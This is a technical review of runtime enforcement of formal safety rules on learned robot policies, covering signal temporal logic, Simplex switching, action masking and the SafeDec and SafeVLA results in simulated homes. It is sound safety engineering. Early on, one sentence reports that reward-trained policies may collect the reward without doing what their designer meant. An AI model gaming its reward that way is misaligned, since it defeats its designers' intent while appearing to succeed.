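# Formal Safety Rules Enforced at Run Time on Robots in Homes, Warehouses and Healthcare

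## What it means to enforce a formal rule on a running robot

Runtime enforcement means keeping a system within stated rules while it operates. A separate component checks each action against a rule written in an exact language before the system takes it, and blocks or changes any action that would break the rule. The theory was developed largely in computer security, where a typical rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a private file. Roboticists now apply it to machines that learn their behaviour from data. For example, a rule may keep a cleaning robot out of a nursery, or a robot arm at least 30 cm from a person's face.

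### Why training does not settle the matter

A learned policy is a model, trained on data, that turns sensor readings and instructions into robot actions. Millions or billions of numerical weights determine its behaviour, and nobody can tell from inspecting them what the robot will do in a given kitchen. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and outputs motion commands.

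Developers train such policies on recorded demonstrations, or by trial and error with a numerical reward for success. Both methods improve average performance, but neither lets a developer specify something the robot must never do and guarantee that it won't. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) adds that these policies generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, and that a policy trained on rewards may collect the reward without doing what its designer meant. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, points out that real-world data sets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so training covers the most critical cases worst.

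*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent VLAs on a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, changing only the robot's hardware and setup. It varied eleven features, each at five levels of severity, including camera position, control loop speed and gripper pad wear. For the eight models tested on all the tasks, the success rate fell from 93.2% with the original setup to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Extra training on altered images helped when the camera moved, but not with faults that leave the image unchanged, such as a calibration error that turns every movement a few degrees off course. An earlier test, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), reports a fall from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to conditions such as camera viewpoint and starting position. It also finds that the models tend to ignore the language instruction altogether, so adding a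 safety rule such as "keep away from the stove" to that instruction is unlikely to have much effect.

Both tests count completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about safety, since a robot that fails to pick up a cup may fail harmlessly. But a rule holding in every test run is the same kind of evidence as a high success rate, and that evidence evidently does not carry over when someone bumps the camera.

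The model that controls a robot can also be trained for safety. Kim and colleagues grant that such training improves typical behaviour, but they object that it puts no barrier between the model's decision and the motors, so nothing stops the action when the model errs in a situation that nobody foresaw.

### Specifications and signal temporal logic

A specification is a rule about behaviour written in a language with exact meaning, so that a program can decide whether a run obeys it. A run is a sequence of states, one for each moment. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and must visit the break room at least once. They write this specification in linear temporal logic, a notation from the 1970s that builds rules out of statements that are true or false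 at each moment.

Robots mostly work with measured quantities such as distance, speed and force, and signal temporal logic (STL), which dates from 2004, can express rules about them. The simplest STL formula compares a quantity with a threshold, for instance "distance > 0.3 m". Larger formulas combine these comparisons using the usual connectives (not, and, or, implies) and three operators that specify when they must hold. Each operator can have a time window, written [a, b]; without one, it applies to the whole run.

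STL gives two kinds of answer. One is yes or no. The other is robustness, a number saying by how much a run satisfies the rule (positive) or breaks it (negative). For a single comparison the robustness is the measured value minus the threshold. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, a software library for computing these values, set out the rules for the operators:

| Formula | The rule holds when | Robustness |
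|---|---|---|
| always[a, b] φ | φ holds at every moment in the window | the smallest robustness of φ in the window |
| eventually[a, b] φ | φ holds at one moment in the window, or more | the largest robustness of φ in the window |
| φ until[a, b] ψ | ψ holds at some moment in the window, and φ holds up to then | for each moment in the window, take the smaller of ψ's robustness at that moment and φ's lowest robustness so far; the answer is the largest of these |

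Suppose a robot approaches a person and its sensor gives distances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 m. The rule is "always more than 0.3 m". Subtracting 0.3 m from each reading gives margins of 0.5, 0.2 and -0.1 m. For an "always" rule, the robustness is the smallest margin, -0.1 m, so the run breaks the rule and the robot is 10 cm too close at its worst moment. For the rule "eventually more than 0.3 m", the robustness is the largest margin, 0.5 m, so the same run would pass.

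The robustness of an "always" rule depends only on the worst moment, so a single bad reading and ten bad minutes can give the same value. If a rule combines a distance and a speed, it compares metres with metres per second, so its robustness depends on the units unless the engineer scales them. The calculation also covers only the moments when the sensor took a reading, so it doesn't show exactly when the robot in the example crossed the 0.3 m line between the second and third readings.

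### Rules that forbid and rules that require

The rule in the example requires that something bad never happen. Theorists call this a safety property, using "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Other rules, called liveness properties, require that something good eventually happen, such as the robot returning to its charger. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the distinction its standard form. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied however long the robot has been running, since it may yet return to its charger.

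Many rules combine safety and liveness. "Keep the lid shut until the blade has stopped" forbids opening the lid early and also requires the blade to stop eventually. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

The difference matters because an enforcer needs a definite point at which to act. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor can enforce only safety rules if it sees only the steps taken so far and can only halt the program it watches. Such a monitor cannot see future steps, so it has no grounds for stopping a run that could still satisfy the rule. Halting would also defeat a rule that the robot must eventually reach its charger, since a halted robot never gets there.

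A rule with a deadline, such as "return within ten minutes", is a safety rule because a violation is visible once the ten minutes are up. Schneider found that a monitor that works by halting the program still cannot enforce such a rule, because halting the program does not stop the clock. A robot therefore needs quite different mechanisms to enforce "never enter the nursery" and "be back by noon", even though both are formally safety rules.

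Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that a monitor that can suppress actions and insert its own can enforce some rules that are not safety rules. They studied software, where actions can often be delayed, but a robot's motion commands usually cannot wait. Fisman and Sudit (2025), in *Runtime Consultants*, observe that holding back or delaying actions is often infeasible in systems that must respond continuously to their surroundings, and they treat the enforcement methods designed for such systems as limited to safety rules.

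Some safety rules cannot be enforced either. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) gives examples and shows that the rule's author can make some of them enforceable, though not all, by also forbidding behaviour that would lead to a violation. The same problem arises in everyday robot use. A person who walks up to a parked robot breaks the rule "always more than 0.3 m" without the robot doing anything. The rule's author can narrow it to what the robot controls, such as "do not move while a person is within 0.3 m", but that is a weaker guarantee.

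### The parts of an enforcer

The enforcer checks the policy's actions against the specification while the robot runs and changes those that would violate it. It helps to consider the enforcer's state estimate, prediction, check, intervention and fallback separately, because each can fail in a different way.

The state estimate gives the enforcer the robot's current position and speed and the person's position. Cameras, laser scanners and joint sensors supply the data, and a second learned model often turns images into a list of objects and their positions.

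The enforcer has to predict the robot's motion because, by the time the sensor in the example reads 0.2 m, the robot has already broken the rule. At the second reading, the enforcer can calculate that the robot has just moved 0.3 m and, at the same speed, will next be at 0.2 m. A more careful method computes a reachable set, which contains every state the robot could reach given the uncertainty about its motion. The action is acceptable if no state in that set breaks the rule.

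The check then evaluates the rule on the predicted run and has to account for braking. If the robot needs 0.25 m to stop, braking at a distance of 0.5 m would bring it to rest at 0.25 m, which is too close. The enforcer therefore has to step in before the distance falls to 0.55 m. In general, the enforcer must check that the robot could still get to safety after the proposed action, not only that the action itself keeps the rule.

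If the check fails, the enforcer intervenes and may switch the robot to a fallback, a simpler behaviour used when the policy's action is refused. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists emergency braking, restricted speed and, for drones, a safe hover as fallbacks. The fallback should bring the robot to a safe state, a condition it can reach and hold without endangering anyone, such as standing still with the motors braked.

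Stopping a robot is not always safe. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove when a child walks into its path. A rule that only rejects the plan would freeze the robot with the pan in its gripper and the child nearby. Their proposed enforcer would instead widen the clearance from 0.3 m, used for an ordinary collision risk, to 1.0 m for a hot object, slow the robot down and send it to a counter further away. The case is a thought experiment, but it shows that the designer has to choose the safe state with the task in mind.

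Schneider gives two further conditions. The enforcer must monitor every relevant action, since a command that reaches the motors by another route goes unchecked. The software it monitors must also be unable to alter the enforcer.

### Four kinds of intervention

The Simplex architecture intervenes by switching controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe (here, the learned policy), a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have proved that the safe controller can keep or bring the system under control from any state in a set called the certified region. As long as the robot will remain inside that region, the monitor can leave the policy in control, even if the policy's commands are odd, because the safe controller can still take over.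 The monitor switches to the safe controller before the robot leaves the region. This safety argument doesn't depend on the policy being correct, so the design suits components that nobody can verify. Engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems.

Enforcing a rule this way can make a robot too cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the policy has only as much freedom as the certified region allows, and that if engineers estimate the region too conservatively, the safe controller will take over when there is no danger. For mobile robots, they propose keeping several safe controllers in reserve and computing the region for the current context while the robot runs.

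Masking suits robots that choose from a list of actions, such as a wheeled robot that decides between forward, left, right and wait. At each step the enforcer removes the forbidden actions and the policy picks from the rest. Masking does not suit an arm with continuously variable joint speeds unless its designers divide the range of motion into discrete steps. The enforcer also has to account for later steps, because if it removes only the actions that break the rule immediately, the robot may reach a state where every action is forbidden.

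Correcting a command as little as possible works for continuous motion. At every control step, the enforcer finds the safe command closest to the policy's command. If the policy commands 0.4 m/s towards a shelf and only 0.25 m/s is safe, the robot moves at 0.25 m/s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, contrasts this gradual adjustment with the abrupt handover of Simplex. Engineers often express the limit with a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the robot's state that is non-negative while the robot is safe. The method has its own drawback, rapid back-and-forth changes in the command, which Jäger and colleagues call chattering.

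Finally, the enforcer may order an action that the policy did not propose. If a rule requires a message to staff after every detected spill, the enforcer can send the message itself. Ligatti and colleagues analysed this power to insert actions, which is the intervention best suited to rules that require an action. It works only when the robot is able to carry out the order. For example, a robot that cannot open doors cannot return to its charger if a closed door blocks the way.

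Designers can combine these two methods. Zheng and colleagues suggest restricting individual actions when a violation is local, and switching to the safe controller when the assumptions behind using the policy no longer hold.

Ligatti and colleagues also give two tests for judging any enforcer. An enforcer is sound if all the behavior it allows obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves unchanged any behavior that already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a robot that never moves satisfies most prohibitions. A complete evaluation therefore needs to report both the violations avoided and how much useful work the robot still did.

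### What a guarantee says

Proofs about enforcers show that the rule holds if the state estimate, the prediction and the rule itself are right. Engineers must use testing and judgement to decide whether those conditions are true of a particular robot in a particular corridor.

The state estimate can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues give the case of a pedestrian whom the perception software leaves out of its model of the scene. Everything computed from that model may be formally correct and still not account for the pedestrian. Even small errors can disrupt a component that relies on numerical positions. In an experiment by Cui and colleagues, adding 2 cm of noise to the low-level controller's position estimate reduced success from 96% to 47%. Corrupting the arm position reported to one VLA did not change its success rate, apparently because the model located the arm from camera images. An enforcer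 that measures distances numerically is more like the controller than the VLA in this respect.

Prediction depends on the robot carrying out its commands accurately. The same benchmark includes faults that make commands execute up to 50% too strongly or too weakly, and faults that rotate movements by up to 25 degrees. Faults of this size would also mislead an enforcer that assumed the robot was working properly.

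Rules usually begin as phrases such as "maintain a safe distance" rather than as formulas. These phrases have no exact meaning until someone specifies the context and the exceptions. A well-formed formula can still misstate what its author intended, in which case the enforcer will apply the wrong rule without error. Numbers that come from testing, such as the distance at which the enforcer intervenes, remain empirical, and Zheng and colleagues warn against treating them as part of the proof.

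Formal verification can, in principle, prove before deployment that a policy obeys its specification from every starting state. Runtime monitoring gives weaker guarantees because it checks only the run in progress, but it works on far more complex robots, according to the survey by Manganaris and colleagues. Verification methods that compute everything a learned controller could do need accurate models of the system, and have mostly worked only on small simulated problems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. However, many of the monitors that work on real robot arms detect unusual situations or known kinds of failure. The survey describes checking precise logical specifications on complex robots as a goal for further research.

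The enforcer is also equipment that can break down, and machinery standards have terms for this. A safety function, such as an emergency stop, is one whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest), and sets a numerical target for each level. A proof that an enforcer's logic is correct does not establish its performance level, because the proof does not cover how often the sensor, the processor or the brake will fail.

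### Which kinds of safety a rule can reach

Kim and colleagues divide robot safety into three parts. Action safety concerns physical limits, so the robot must avoid collisions, keep every joint within its range and not use excessive force. Decision safety means that the action makes sense in context. Putting a soft toy on a hot stove is unsafe even though it may involve no collision, and a filter that checks only geometry cannot distinguish situations where handing over a knife is dangerous from those where it is helpful. Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time.

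Formal rules fit action safety best because STL rules are written in terms of measurable quantities such as distances and forces. They can cover decision safety only where another component has already recognised the toy and the stove. Human-centred safety is hard to define with fixed thresholds because people differ in what they regard as safe, and their views change with experience.

The paper therefore argues that no single safeguard is enough. It proposes two gates, along with monitors that draw on perception, planning and control. The decision gate screens plans and may reject one or ask the user to clarify. The action gate limits motor commands regardless of the plan. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on worked scenarios and the paper's reading of earlier research, and the paper does not test the complete design in an experiment. The paper also acknowledges that if the decision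 gate uses a large pretrained model, that model may share training data with the policy and make the same mistakes. The decision gate may also be slow, so the paper suggests that the action gate impose conservative limits on movement until the decision gate finishes.

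## Forbidden areas and time limits for robots that navigate homes

A robot that finds or fetches things in a home spends most of its time driving from room to room, so many of the rules an owner would want concern where it may drive and when it must arrive. For example, it might have to keep out of the nursery or return to its charger before the battery runs out. Several learned policies for this work choose each step from a short list of moves, such as driving 20 cm forward or turning 30 degrees. An enforcer can remove the moves that would break a rule from that list.

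*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) presents an enforcer of this kind for three existing policies. The enforcer changes only how the robot picks its next move, not the policy's weights, so an engineer can give the robot a new rule without retraining the policy.

### Four rules about places

SafeDec's rules refer to regions on the floor plan. In the simplest case, a region R is a rectangle, and the statement "R" is true when the robot's position is inside it. The rooms in the last column are invented examples.

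| Rule | Formula | Household reading |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid areas | always (not R1 and not R2 and ...) | Never enter the nursery or the area in front of the stove |
| Visit in order | (always not R2) or ((not R2) until R1) | Stay out of the bedroom until after driving over the cleaning mat |
| Never return | always (R0 implies always (not R0 implies always not R0)) | After leaving the sickroom, do not go back in |
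| Stay inside | always (R1 or R2 or ...) | Stay in the kitchen, the hall or the living room |

The first half of the ordering rule allows a robot to comply by never entering the bedroom. On its own, the second half, "(not R2) until R1", would require the robot to visit the mat, because "until" requires its second condition to come true at some point. Including the first half makes the rule a pure safety property, and Kapoor and colleagues limit SafeDec to rules of this type.

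Under the "never return" formula, once the robot has been in the sickroom and left, it must never go back in. A robot also obeys the rule if it never goes in, or if it goes in and never comes out.

The first and last rules in the table depend only on the robot's next position. The other two also depend on where the robot has been, so they may allow it through a doorway in one run and forbid it in another. SafeDec therefore evaluates the formula on the whole run so far plus the predicted next position. An earlier version of *SafeDec* covered only the "avoid" and "stay inside" rules and checked only the predicted position.

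Robustness for these rules is a distance in metres. Suppose a forbidden square runs from 2 to 3 m along one wall and from 4 to 5 m along the other. A robot at 1.7 m and 4.5 m has a robustness of 0.3 m, because it would have to drive 0.3 m to get inside. At 2.1 m and 4.5 m, its robustness is -0.1 m, because it is inside the square and 0.1 m from the nearest edge.

The project's web page, *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models*, motivates the work with a more ambitious rule, that the robot should not enter the bedroom while carrying food. To check this rule, the enforcer would need to know what is in the gripper as well as the floor plan and the robot's position.

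### Blocking a move or making it less likely

SafeDec adapts constrained decoding from language models. A language model writes text one piece at a time. It computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next piece. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the text has to follow a fixed format, such as JSON, software can set the logit of every piece that would break the format to minus infinity. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, those pieces have zero probability and the model never picks them.

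The navigation policies work in much the same way, except that they output moves instead of text. Whether a move is acceptable depends on where it takes the robot, so software can't check it from the output alone, as it can when checking text against a format. SafeDec therefore also needs a motion model, and it uses the unicycle model, which treats the robot as a point that drives along its heading or turns on the spot.

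At each step, the policy uses the camera images and the instruction to compute a logit for every possible move. The motion model then predicts where each move would take the robot, and the STLCG++ library evaluates the rule on each predicted run, which takes about a hundredth of a millisecond. SafeDec adjusts the logits, and the robot draws its move from the resulting probabilities.

The adjustment comes in two versions. Hard masking sets the logit to minus infinity if the predicted run breaks the rule, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Soft reweighting blocks nothing. It computes

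new logit = old logit + β · exp(α · robustness)

for every move, so that moves with a larger safety margin gain more. The engineer chooses α, which sets how sharply the bonus grows with the margin, and β, which sets how much the bonus counts against the policy's own preferences.

An invented example shows the difference. A robot can step forward, left or right. Its policy ranks the forward step highest, but that step would take the robot 10 cm into a forbidden area. In both soft versions, α is 1.

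| | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Robustness after the move (m) | -0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Probability, policy alone | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| Probability, hard masking | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Probability, soft, β = 1 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| Probability, soft, β = 10 | 0.05% | 1.4% | 98.5% |

With β = 1, the bonus for going forward is exp(-0.1), or 0.90, which raises its logit to 2.90. The logit for turning left rises by 1.35 to 2.35, and the logit for turning right rises by 1.82 to 2.32. Forward is still the most likely move, and the robot drives into the area almost half the time.

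With β = 10, the robot hardly ever goes forward, but the probability of going left also falls from 23% to 1.4%, even though left was safe and the policy preferred it to right. Soft reweighting keeps rewarding clearance after a move is already safe, so a strong setting pushes the robot away from the forbidden area even where the task calls for passing close by. Hard masking does not change the policy's relative preference between left and right.

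Kapoor and colleagues offer the soft version because the motion model is only approximate. A move that seems to graze the forbidden area may be harmless, and a robot that keeps some chance of making that move can recover from a wrong prediction. They accept that the robot will sometimes break the rule. That may be reasonable for a preference, such as keeping off the good carpet, but it is poorly suited to keeping a robot out of a nursery.

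### Results in simulated homes

Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec in 200 computer-generated homes in AI2-THOR, a simulator with photorealistic household interiors. The robot received instructions such as "find an alarm clock". The three policies were SPOC, which learned by imitating shortest paths, PoliFormer, which learned by trial and error, and FLaRe, which is SPOC trained further by trial and error. For the "avoid" rule, the team placed forbidden areas of one square metre at random. For the "stay inside" rule, they allowed the robot only in some randomly chosen rooms of each home.

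They compared SafeDec with the unmodified policies and with a filter modelled on the Simplex architecture. The filter lets the policy pick a move as usual, but if that move would break the rule, the robot turns on the spot instead. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of 200 episodes in which the robot kept the rule, followed by the percentage in which it completed its task.

| Rule and policy | No enforcement | Filter | Hard masking | Soft reweighting |
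|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| Avoid, FLaRe | 75.5 / 82.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
| Avoid, PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |
| Stay inside, SPOC | 78.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 76.5 | 95.5 / 80.0 |
| Stay inside, FLaRe | 68.0 / 81.0 | 100 / 66.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 80.0 / 71.5 |
| Stay inside, PoliFormer | 73.0 / 81.5 | 100 / 67.5 | 100 / 72.5 | 85.5 / 77.5 |

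Across all four rules, the unmodified policies complied in 68 to 84% of episodes. They had no information about the rules, so this mostly reflects how often the forbidden area lay in the robot's path. Hard masking and the filter both raised compliance to 100%, but masking's task success rate was 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher than the filter's. Kapoor and colleagues' conference poster gives the gain as 0.5 to 3 points, but PoliFormer gained 5 under the "stay inside" rule.

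These differences are small. Half a point is one episode out of 200, and even 5 points could be chance in a test of this size, although masking did better in all six comparisons in the table. It is also reasonable to expect masking to do better, because when the filter refuses a move, the robot makes a fixed turn unrelated to its task, whereas masking lets it take the policy's next-best option. Kapoor and colleagues add that these policies base each move on their own earlier moves, so a forced turn leaves the policy with a history it would not have produced itself.

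Masking lowered task success by 1 to 13.5 points compared with no enforcement. That overstates the loss, because the unmodified policies are credited with finding the alarm clock even when they drove through a forbidden area to reach it. A fairer measure counts only the episodes in which the robot both completed the task and kept the rule. Under the "avoid" rule, SPOC's rate on this measure is at most 72% without enforcement, because it kept the rule in only 72% of episodes, and 72.5% with masking. FLaRe's rate is at most 75.5% without enforcement and 81% with masking. Under "stay inside", the rate with masking is 0.5 to 1.5 points below the upper limit for the unmodified policies, which they would reach only if they completed the task in every episode in which they kept the rule.

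Soft reweighting preserved more task success than hard masking in all six cases and slightly exceeded the unmodified policy's task success in two, but it let the robot break the rule in 4.5 to 20% of episodes. With PoliFormer, raising β to 10 improved both compliance and task success, but raising it further reduced task success. With FLaRe, task success fell whenever compliance improved.

### Training a policy to avoid violations

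The main alternative is to train the policy to behave safely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this in the same simulator, starting from SPOC. During training, the policy earns a reward for completing the task and incurs a cost of 1 for each violation. One violation is touching and disturbing dangerous equipment, such as a gas canister or a handsaw. Another is disturbing a fragile collection, which the software defines as a group of movable objects that stand close together. It counts a violation if the robot touches and shifts any object in the group.

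The training method weighs the cost against the reward with an adjustable multiplier. The multiplier rises while the average cost per episode is above a set limit, which penalizes violations more heavily, and falls once the cost is below the limit. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 per episode.

In 200 houses not used in training, the policy found the target object in 86.5% of episodes at an average cost of 1.854, compared with 82.2% and 12.356 for FLaRe. This is a large improvement, but the limit applies to the average cost and is above zero, so the method permits some violations by design. The cost also rose to about 3.1 when the researchers changed the colours of the walls and floors.

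Unlike SafeDec, SafeVLA learned to be careful around fragile objects that appear on no floor plan, and it stayed careful even when the task was impossible. In episodes that almost no policy could complete, FLaRe had an average cost of 71.68, mostly from repeated collisions, while SafeVLA's was 2.20. However, SafeVLA needs new training for each new rule, and training the navigation policy alone took 15 million simulated steps on eight high-end processors. *Logic-VLA* (2026), which uses further training to build STL rules into a VLA, would also need new training if an owner wanted a type of rule that the original training had not covered.

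The two approaches can work together. When Kapoor and colleagues added SafeDec to SafeVLA, the safety cost fell from 0.205 to 0.015, so a check at run time could prevent violations that remained after training. They ran their own test, so the 0.205 is not comparable with the 1.854 above.

### What the guarantee depends on

SafeDec guarantees that the robot's moves satisfy the rule if the motion model is right. The enforcer also needs the robot's exact position and a map with the forbidden areas marked on it. A simulator provides all of this, but in a home somebody has to draw the areas, and the robot has to work out its position from its sensors.

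Kapoor and colleagues tested one of these conditions by adding random errors of about 1 cm (5% of a normal forward step) and 1 degree (3.3% of a normal turn) to each step of the robot's motion. According to the earlier version of *SafeDec*, the share of episodes in which the robot kept the "avoid" rule under hard masking fell from 100% to 96.0% for SPOC, 95.5% for FLaRe and 97.0% for PoliFormer. Under soft reweighting, it fell from 93.0% to 88.0% for SPOC, from 83.0% to 81.0% for FLaRe and from 87.5% to 84.0% for PoliFormer.

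The team describes this as graceful degradation, which is accurate as an average. But an owner who wants the robot never to enter the nursery would see violations rise from none to one in every 20 or 30 trips, because of errors that a worn wheel or a thick rug could easily cause. A simple remedy is to draw the forbidden area a little larger than it is. If the robot measures its position again at each step, each prediction is off by only a centimetre or so, and a margin of several centimetres would cover almost all of the error. If it estimates its position by adding up its own movements, the errors accumulate and soon exceed any fixed margin.

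A margin is necessary anyway, because the rule applies only to the robot's centre. If the centre stays 5 cm outside the line, part of the base, and perhaps the whole arm, will still be over it. The enforcer also checks the position only at the end of each 20 cm step, so the robot can cut across the corner of a forbidden area between checks undetected.

A more basic problem with looking only one step ahead is that the robot can reach a state where every move breaks the rule. The simulated robots avoid this under the "avoid" rule because a robot outside the area can always turn on the spot and stay outside. A heavier and faster robot does not have this option. If it needs 50 cm to stop and is 40 cm from the line, it will cross even under full braking, but a one-step check may still let it continue because its next position is outside the area. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) make a similar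 criticism in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, saying that safety measures for VLAs only prevent collisions caused by the robot's next action.

Hard masking also fails once the robot has broken an "always" rule. If an error carries the robot into the nursery, the violation remains part of the run, so no later action can satisfy the rule. The mask then sets every logit to minus infinity, which leaves softmax undefined. A working system needs a separate instruction for this case, such as leaving by the shortest route.

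### Reaching the charger in time

A one-step check can't enforce a deadline. For example, the rule "reach a charger within 60 steps" is written in STL as eventually[0, 60] charger. Driving away from the charger doesn't break this rule at step 5 or at step 50. The check detects a violation only at step 60, when no move can prevent it.

Suppose the charger is 8 m away down a straight corridor, which is 40 steps of 20 cm, and the robot drives in the opposite direction. After ten steps it is 50 steps from the charger and has 50 steps left. From then on it has to back up towards the charger at every step. Stopping for even one step would break the rule, so it is not a safe fallback here.

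In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) handle forbidden areas and time limits by adding a second policy designed only to satisfy the rule. Its inputs include the floor plan and the charger's location, but not what the owner asked the robot to find. Engineers can produce this policy by any method that works. The paper uses two, both based on trial and error in simulation. One is called TGPO, and the other shapes the reward with a "funnel", a limit on the robot's robustness that tightens over time.

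At each step, the enforcer simulates the robot making each move on the list and then following the second policy until the deadline. It joins each predicted run to the run so far and computes the robustness of the whole. If the result is positive, the robot could still satisfy the rule after making that move, so the enforcer permits it. In the corridor example, the enforcer permits driving away for the first ten steps and forbids it after that.

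The enforcer then changes the main policy's probabilities as little as possible. Yüksel and Aksaray measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

D(p, q) = sum over all moves of p(move) · ln(p(move) / q(move))

The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Here q is the set the policy proposed, and p is the set the robot will use. The task is to find the p that gives forbidden moves zero probability and has the smallest divergence from q. The solution is to set the probabilities of forbidden moves to zero and divide the others by Z, the total probability that the policy gave to permitted moves.

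Any other way of spreading probability over the permitted moves has a divergence of ln(1/Z) plus its own divergence from this solution. Divergence is never negative, so no other way has a smaller divergence than this solution. In the earlier three-move example, Z is 0.37, so the smallest possible change is ln(1/0.37), or about 1.

This solution is identical to hard masking, since setting a logit to minus infinity also removes the move and scales up the rest in proportion. Yüksel and Aksaray change the test that a move has to pass. Their derivation also shows that SafeDec's masking makes the smallest possible change at each step, but this result doesn't extend to the whole route. A policy that steers the robot toward the nursery will still take it the length of the corridor before it is turned back at the door, whereas a planner that took the ban into account from the start would have chosen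 another route.

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot will satisfy the rule if it moves exactly as the motion model predicts and the second policy can satisfy the rule from the starting position. Whenever the second policy can satisfy the rule from where the robot is now, at least one move is permitted, namely the one that the second policy would make. After any permitted move, the second policy can by definition still satisfy the rule, so the same reasoning applies at the next step and the robot never reaches a dead end. The second policy always makes the same move in the same situation, so engineers can check whether it can satisfy the rule from the starting position with a single simulated run before the robot sets off.

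If the motion model is wrong, the robot may still have no permitted move. It then follows the second policy to try to satisfy the rule, but may fail. It also follows this policy if the main task ends before the rule is satisfied, so a robot that finds the alarm clock early still drives to its charger.

### Results with deadlines

In one demonstration, Yüksel and Aksaray gave the same FLaRe policy the same instruction, "find an alarm clock", under three conditions in a simulated home with one alarm clock in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. Without enforcement, the robot drove straight to the bedroom. They then required it to reach the charger within 150 steps, stay there for 10 steps and keep out of the bedroom. The robot went to the charger, waited, and found the clock in the bathroom. Under a second rule, it had to check the stove before charging and keep out of the bathroom. It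 drove to the kitchen counter, turned to face the stove, charged, and found the clock in the bedroom.

In the main test, the rule required the robot to visit three places within 180 steps, in any order, and avoid two forbidden areas throughout. The robot also had to find a laptop. The researchers ran each combination of policies 200 times. The robot satisfied the rule in every run with enforcement and in none without it. The failures without enforcement were expected, since a policy for finding a laptop isn't designed to visit three unrelated places. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot also found the laptop.

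| Main policy | No enforcement | Second policy trained with funnel | Second policy trained with TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| PoliFormer | 100 | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| FLaRe | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

SPOC lost the most, between 10 and 22.5 points. It learned only by imitation, and such policies tend to do badly in situations missing from their demonstrations, such as starting a search from a corner of the house where another policy has taken the robot. FLaRe, which had further training by trial and error, lost at most 4.5 points.

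The choice of second policy also affected task success. The enforcer permits a move only if the second policy could still meet the deadline afterwards. If that policy takes detours, the enforcer forbids moves from which a more direct policy would have arrived in time, which leaves the robot less time for its task. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest this as a likely reason why TGPO reduced task success more than the funnel method did, although both provide the same guarantee.

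All 200 runs used the same house layout and laptop location, so they provide little evidence about other homes. Kapoor and colleagues used 200 different homes. The method also assumes that the house does not change. A closed door on the way to the charger would block the predicted route, and the enforcer might not detect this until it was too late for the robot to take another.

Every rule in this method, including a ban on entering an area, has a time window, and the enforcer stops checking the rule when the window ends. In the alarm clock example, the ban on the bedroom lasted 160 steps, while a run could last up to 500. A permanent ban would need a window as long as the robot's whole working period, or a separate check that never expires. Longer windows take more computation because the enforcer has to simulate every candidate move to the end of the window. With six moves and 180 steps,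 the first decision already requires more than a thousand simulated steps. Yüksel and Aksaray list scalability and weaker modelling assumptions as future work.

Both methods are research prototypes whose published results come from simulation. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) describes a related method that its developers also tried on a real robot. Software tracks the robot's progress through an instruction written in linear temporal logic. It scores the moves that the learned policy proposes, using a second learned model to predict what each sequence of moves is likely to achieve. Engineers therefore do not have to define robustness for every goal, but a wrong prediction can lead the robot to choose the wrong move, so the method lacks the kind of proof that Yüksel and Aksaray offer. For safety rules with a measurable margin, such as a distance, an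 optional controller uses robustness to adjust the chosen moves.

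## Keeping a robot arm from hitting things near its task

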